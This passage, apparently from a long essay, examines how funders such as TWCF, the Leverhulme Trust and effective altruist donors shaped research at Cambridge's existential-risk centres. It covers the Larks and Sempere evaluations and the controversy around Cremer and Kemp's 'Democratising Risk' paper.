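But a grant can account for most of a subject's growth even if the subject is older than the grant. Dasgupta was already interested in future generations, but TWCF's money gave CSER a full-time philosopher, Beard, who went on to write several papers on population ethics. One, written with Patrick Kaczmarek, responded to the argument that extinction wrongs nobody because people who never exist can't be harmed. They argued that we can wrong future people by failing to benefit them, even if we don't harm them. In another paper, they argued that earlier generations made sacrifices for the future, which gives us a reason not to waste those sacrifices. Dasgupta might have written similar work alone, but probably less of it.

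The volcano research came about differently, because TWCF paid for a post on communicating global risks in general. If CSER had appointed a specialist in vaccination campaigns instead of Mani, the same grant would probably have led to papers about vaccines. CSER's choice of candidate mattered more than TWCF's choice of project, and TWCF could not easily have predicted the result.

Nuclear weapons, by contrast, were studied without a known grant. In 2019 Shahar Avin and Sonja Amadae, who became CSER's director in 2025, wrote a chapter on the risks of combining machine learning with nuclear weapons. Avin was employed at CSER and evidently had time to work on it. This sort of work costs little if the centre already employs the right person, so it won't appear in a list of grants.

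The focus on systemic risk seems to have come from CSER rather than TWCF. CSER appears to have developed the approach under the first grant and then used it to win the second, which was meant to study how one danger sets off another. The 2018 classification by Avin, Rees and others had already treated catastrophes in that way. Avin and colleagues later gave the committee an example. They recommended asking how heat and rising seas would each interact with food shortages, wars and attempts at geoengineering, rather than whether either could cause a global disaster on its own.

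The same submission named global justice as one of the two themes that people who assess extreme risks often neglect. By then, CSER had used money from the Isaac Newton Trust to hire a researcher on global justice. The Trust's public description of the grant doesn't specify a subject, so CSER may well have chosen it.

CFI's research on the stories people tell about AI and on animal minds was part of the original plans. Neither subject would obviously have pleased a funder worried about superintelligence, but the Leverhulme Trust was not such a funder. Gender research is the subject a donor is most likely to have created. The known CFI project on gender and technology began with Gaw's gift, although fairness was among Price's first projects and Cambridge already had a Centre for Gender Studies. Even so, somebody at Cambridge probably had to suggest the project to her or agree to it.

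Open Philanthropy could hardly have shaped CFI's original plan, because according to *Timeline of AI safety* it made AI safety a focus area in 2016, the year after the Leverhulme Trust awarded the grant. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was in the field earlier, and AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* credits FLI's grants with an increase in small technical projects in 2016. But the joint Oxford and Cambridge centre used money from the same FLI grant competition for policy research, which suggests that the applicants' own skills mattered a good deal.

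Matching papers to grants is imprecise. Two of the decision theory papers that Yang Liu published while at CSER mention neither the centre nor its funders.

### Larks's reviews of CSER

Each winter from 2016 to 2021, a donor writing as Larks reviewed AI safety organisations to help other donors in the effective altruism movement decide where to give. Larks compared the job to a securities analyst's and tried to judge each group's output against its budget. The reviews are also a useful source on CSER's finances, since the centre evidently shared figures that are not on its website.

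In the first review, in December 2016, Larks found no published research on CSER's website, more than four years after the founders had announced the centre. CSER replied that it had papers in peer review. Larks credited CSER with helping to win the Leverhulme grant, but wondered whether a second centre in the same city might have the same trouble hiring. The later reviews were somewhat more favourable.

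| Review | Output | Spending | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Some papers now on the website | Budget of about £750,000, a little under half for AI | Needed new funds once its grants ran out in 2019 |
| 2018 | More than in previous years | Budget of about $1 million | About 15 months of reserves |
| 2019 | Papers on a wide range of subjects | £801,000 in 2018–19 | Funding to decline from early 2021; last grants to end by mid-2024 |
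| 2020 | Third in citations for AI safety work that was not technical | £854,000 in 2019–20 | Unchanged |
| 2021 | Included a paper on AI and competition law that Larks called excellent | About £1.3 million | Grants to start ending in early 2022, the last by mid-2024 |

The 2021 review gives the spending in dollars, probably by mistake. Its figure for 2020 is the same number that appeared in pounds a year earlier, and CSER had planned to spend £1.2 million in 2020–21.

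CSER spent £789,000 in 2017–18. If it used the first Templeton grant evenly, at roughly £600,000 a year, TWCF covered about three-quarters of that. By 2021 the second grant, at about £410,000 a year, covered only around a third of the centre's spending. TWCF was therefore in a much stronger position to shape CSER's research in the early years, when the centre did so much philosophy. CSER must also have had considerably more money from other sources in 2021 than the published awards account for.

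Larks's main complaint, from 2018 onwards, was that CSER chose too wide a range of topics. Larks also criticised particular papers, some of them quite sharply. When the CSER researcher Asaf Tzachor wrote about a new technology for making animal feed that could replace soybeans, Larks replied that if a soybean shortage were likely, farmers and traders would have every reason to deal with it, and the price of soybean futures would reflect it.

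Ellen Quigley argued that large investors should press companies to protect the environment, because an investor who owns part of every company suffers when one of them pollutes. Larks pointed out that such an investor would have an even better reason to want companies to raise their prices together, as a cartel does. This is a difficulty for the argument, though it does not show that investors can't reduce pollution.

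CSER also compared unfavourably with other groups. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American organisation, spent about $117,000 in 2017 and published a good deal. Larks gave significant sums that year to it and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nothing to CSER.

Larks's method was bound to undervalue some of CSER's work. The reviews concentrated on AI and counted papers but not advice to governments, because an outsider can't easily tell what such advice achieved. They mostly left out climate change, on the grounds that many other people worked on it. A centre with half its staff on biology, climate and law could do very well by its own standards and still look expensive. In 2021 Larks also warned readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation in the review, but could not say what the conflicts were.

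### Was the work spread too thin?

Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, gave the harshest verdict on CSER. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), he skimmed the past research of the people on CSER's website and judged whether it looked valuable from a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to the distant future. He counted about five researchers as "aligned" and around fourteen as "unaligned or unproductive", and was unsure about four. He thought CSER had a small group of strong researchers and too many others.

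By this count, about 60 per cent of the researchers were wasting a longtermist donor's money. Sempere labelled the section an unmitigated personal view and reported that commenters had called the assessment "almost unfairly subjective". The category is also a problem, because it groups a productive ecologist who has different priorities with somebody who does no work. Larks wrote later that year that the verdict matched their own impression, but Larks was looking at the same website with similar values, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

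Both evaluators asked what a longtermist donor would get for an extra pound. But the Grantham Foundation was not paying for longtermist research, and the researcher it funded on population and the environment would have been failing at the job if Sempere had found their work perfectly aligned with longtermist priorities. The low score is therefore some evidence that CSER's other funders had made it independent of those priorities. However, one would expect the same low score from a badly managed centre that let people study whatever they liked.

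CSER defends its breadth on the grounds that nobody yet knows how a global catastrophe would happen. Avin and colleagues argue that a hazard is dangerous only in combination with the systems it hits. An earthquake, for example, becomes a disaster where it can bring down infrastructure. They also found weaknesses relevant to several dangers, such as the difficulty democracies have in agreeing on facts during a crisis. A centre that had chosen two or three hazards in 2015 might never have looked for these. Within five years of CSER's first appointments, Covid-19 also turned a subject that had mostly concerned specialists into an urgent one for everyone.

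This is a good argument for covering several risks, but a weaker one for any particular paper. It would justify a study of how food shortages make wars worse much more easily than a study of luck and fairness between generations, which CSER also published. Researchers in a young field can learn from breadth only if somebody drops the subjects that turn out not to matter. Some subjects are dropped automatically when short grants end, but that may not be when the research stops being useful.

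Larks and Sempere wrote about CSER as it was between 2016 and 2021. Since then it has changed directors more than once, started a master's course and lost many of the people Sempere counted. Their judgements record what one group of donors wanted at the time, but they are a poor guide to whether CSER deserves money in 2026.

### "Democratising Risk"

Around the end of 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and CSER's Luke Kemp published a paper criticising the field of existential risk. They objected to what they called the techno-utopian approach, which draws on longtermism, utilitarianism and the hope of using technology to transcend human limits. They thought it was the field's original and most influential approach, and that it built moral values into what looked like neutral analysis. For example, they found little peer-reviewed support for the policy of speeding up protective technologies while slowing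 dangerous ones. They wanted more kinds of people in the field, methods borrowed from other areas of risk assessment, and more democratic policymaking.

Their account of writing the paper attracted at least as much attention as the paper itself. In *Democratising Risk*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, Cremer and Kemp (2021) wrote that the published paper was version 28 and that more than twenty people had reviewed it. They had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to disagree. They said many reviewers were helpful, but others, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. Some told Cremer and Kemp privately that criticising central figures could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

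Cremer and Kemp added that they did not know whether these fears were justified. They had worried about their own and their institutions' funding, and reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors. Their proposed remedies included breaking up the large funding bodies and making every organisation less dependent on effective altruists and technology billionaires.

The replies from funders were friendly. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help find money for serious criticism of its ideas. A grantmaker identified only as Nick wrote that the paper would not be a "black mark" against the authors or their institutions in his decisions. Somebody from Open Philanthropy agreed and added that whoever had given the warnings did not speak for the organisation. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf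 of other donors, also expressed interest in paying for critiques.

These assurances have some value, because a grantmaker who made them in public and then punished the authors would look very bad. But they were easy to give once the paper was out, and they could not help anyone who had already decided to keep quiet. Nobody can count those people, because they left no papers. One anonymous participant in the discussion wrote that open disagreement would probably end their chances of a job or a grant in the movement.

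Many readers simply thought the paper was weak. One commenter, Rubi, complained that it covered too much, asserted more than it argued, and ignored obvious replies. Others thought it was unfair to Nick Bostrom, who had discussed worldwide surveillance as a response to technologies that might or might not exist. The authors answered that Bostrom had published the idea in a policy journal, with a box on its policy implications, and that officials might miss his qualifications.

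Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led CSER at the time, had read a draft. According to the authors, he called it polemical and advised them to concentrate on one section but also to compare the approach with its alternatives, advice they found contradictory. He wrote in the discussion that he had not seen the final version and imagined it was much improved. Nothing in the exchange suggests that he tried to stop publication or warned them about money. Although he disliked the draft, he let his employee publish the paper, as a university would expect of a director.

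Rubi also argued that funders should be able to stop paying for consistently bad arguments, but that they will tend to find an argument bad when they disagree with it. One commenter suggested that having more funders would help. Another agreed, because rejection by many independent funders would be better evidence that the work was poor. But this commenter warned that funders who think alike would behave much like a single funder, and that funders who disagree strongly would pay for projects the others consider harmful. The first replied that several funders, even like-minded ones, would be much less likely than one to turn people down for upsetting a particular person.

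Kemp's position at Cambridge gave him some protection. No direct grant from Open Philanthropy to CSER is known, and in 2021 much of the centre's money came from TWCF, the Isaac Newton Trust and others with no stake in the dispute. Kemp would probably not have lost his salary by offending Open Philanthropy. But having several funders protected the centre better than its staff, because a researcher on a temporary contract also has to think about the next job, and many other jobs in the field depended on effective altruist money.

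CSER's later funding does not settle whether the warnings were right. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended its largest grant to CSER in the first half of 2021, before the paper came out, and has listed none to the centre itself since. This could be a punishment, or CSER may not have applied again. In 2024 SFF recommended almost twice as much as its 2021 grant for an AI programme that CSER shares with CFI. FLI, which also depends on technology donors, awarded CSER $1 million in the year after the paper. Kemp was still on a published list of CSER's members in August 2026.

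*How democratic is effective altruism really* quotes Cremer's complaint that effective altruists had left 253 comments on the paper and congratulated themselves on an essay competition for critics, but had adopted none of her suggestions. Cremer (2023), in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, described existential risk as a field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs". That was a fair description of FHI in its last years, but it was much less true of the centre where her co-author worked, whose largest known funder was TWCF.
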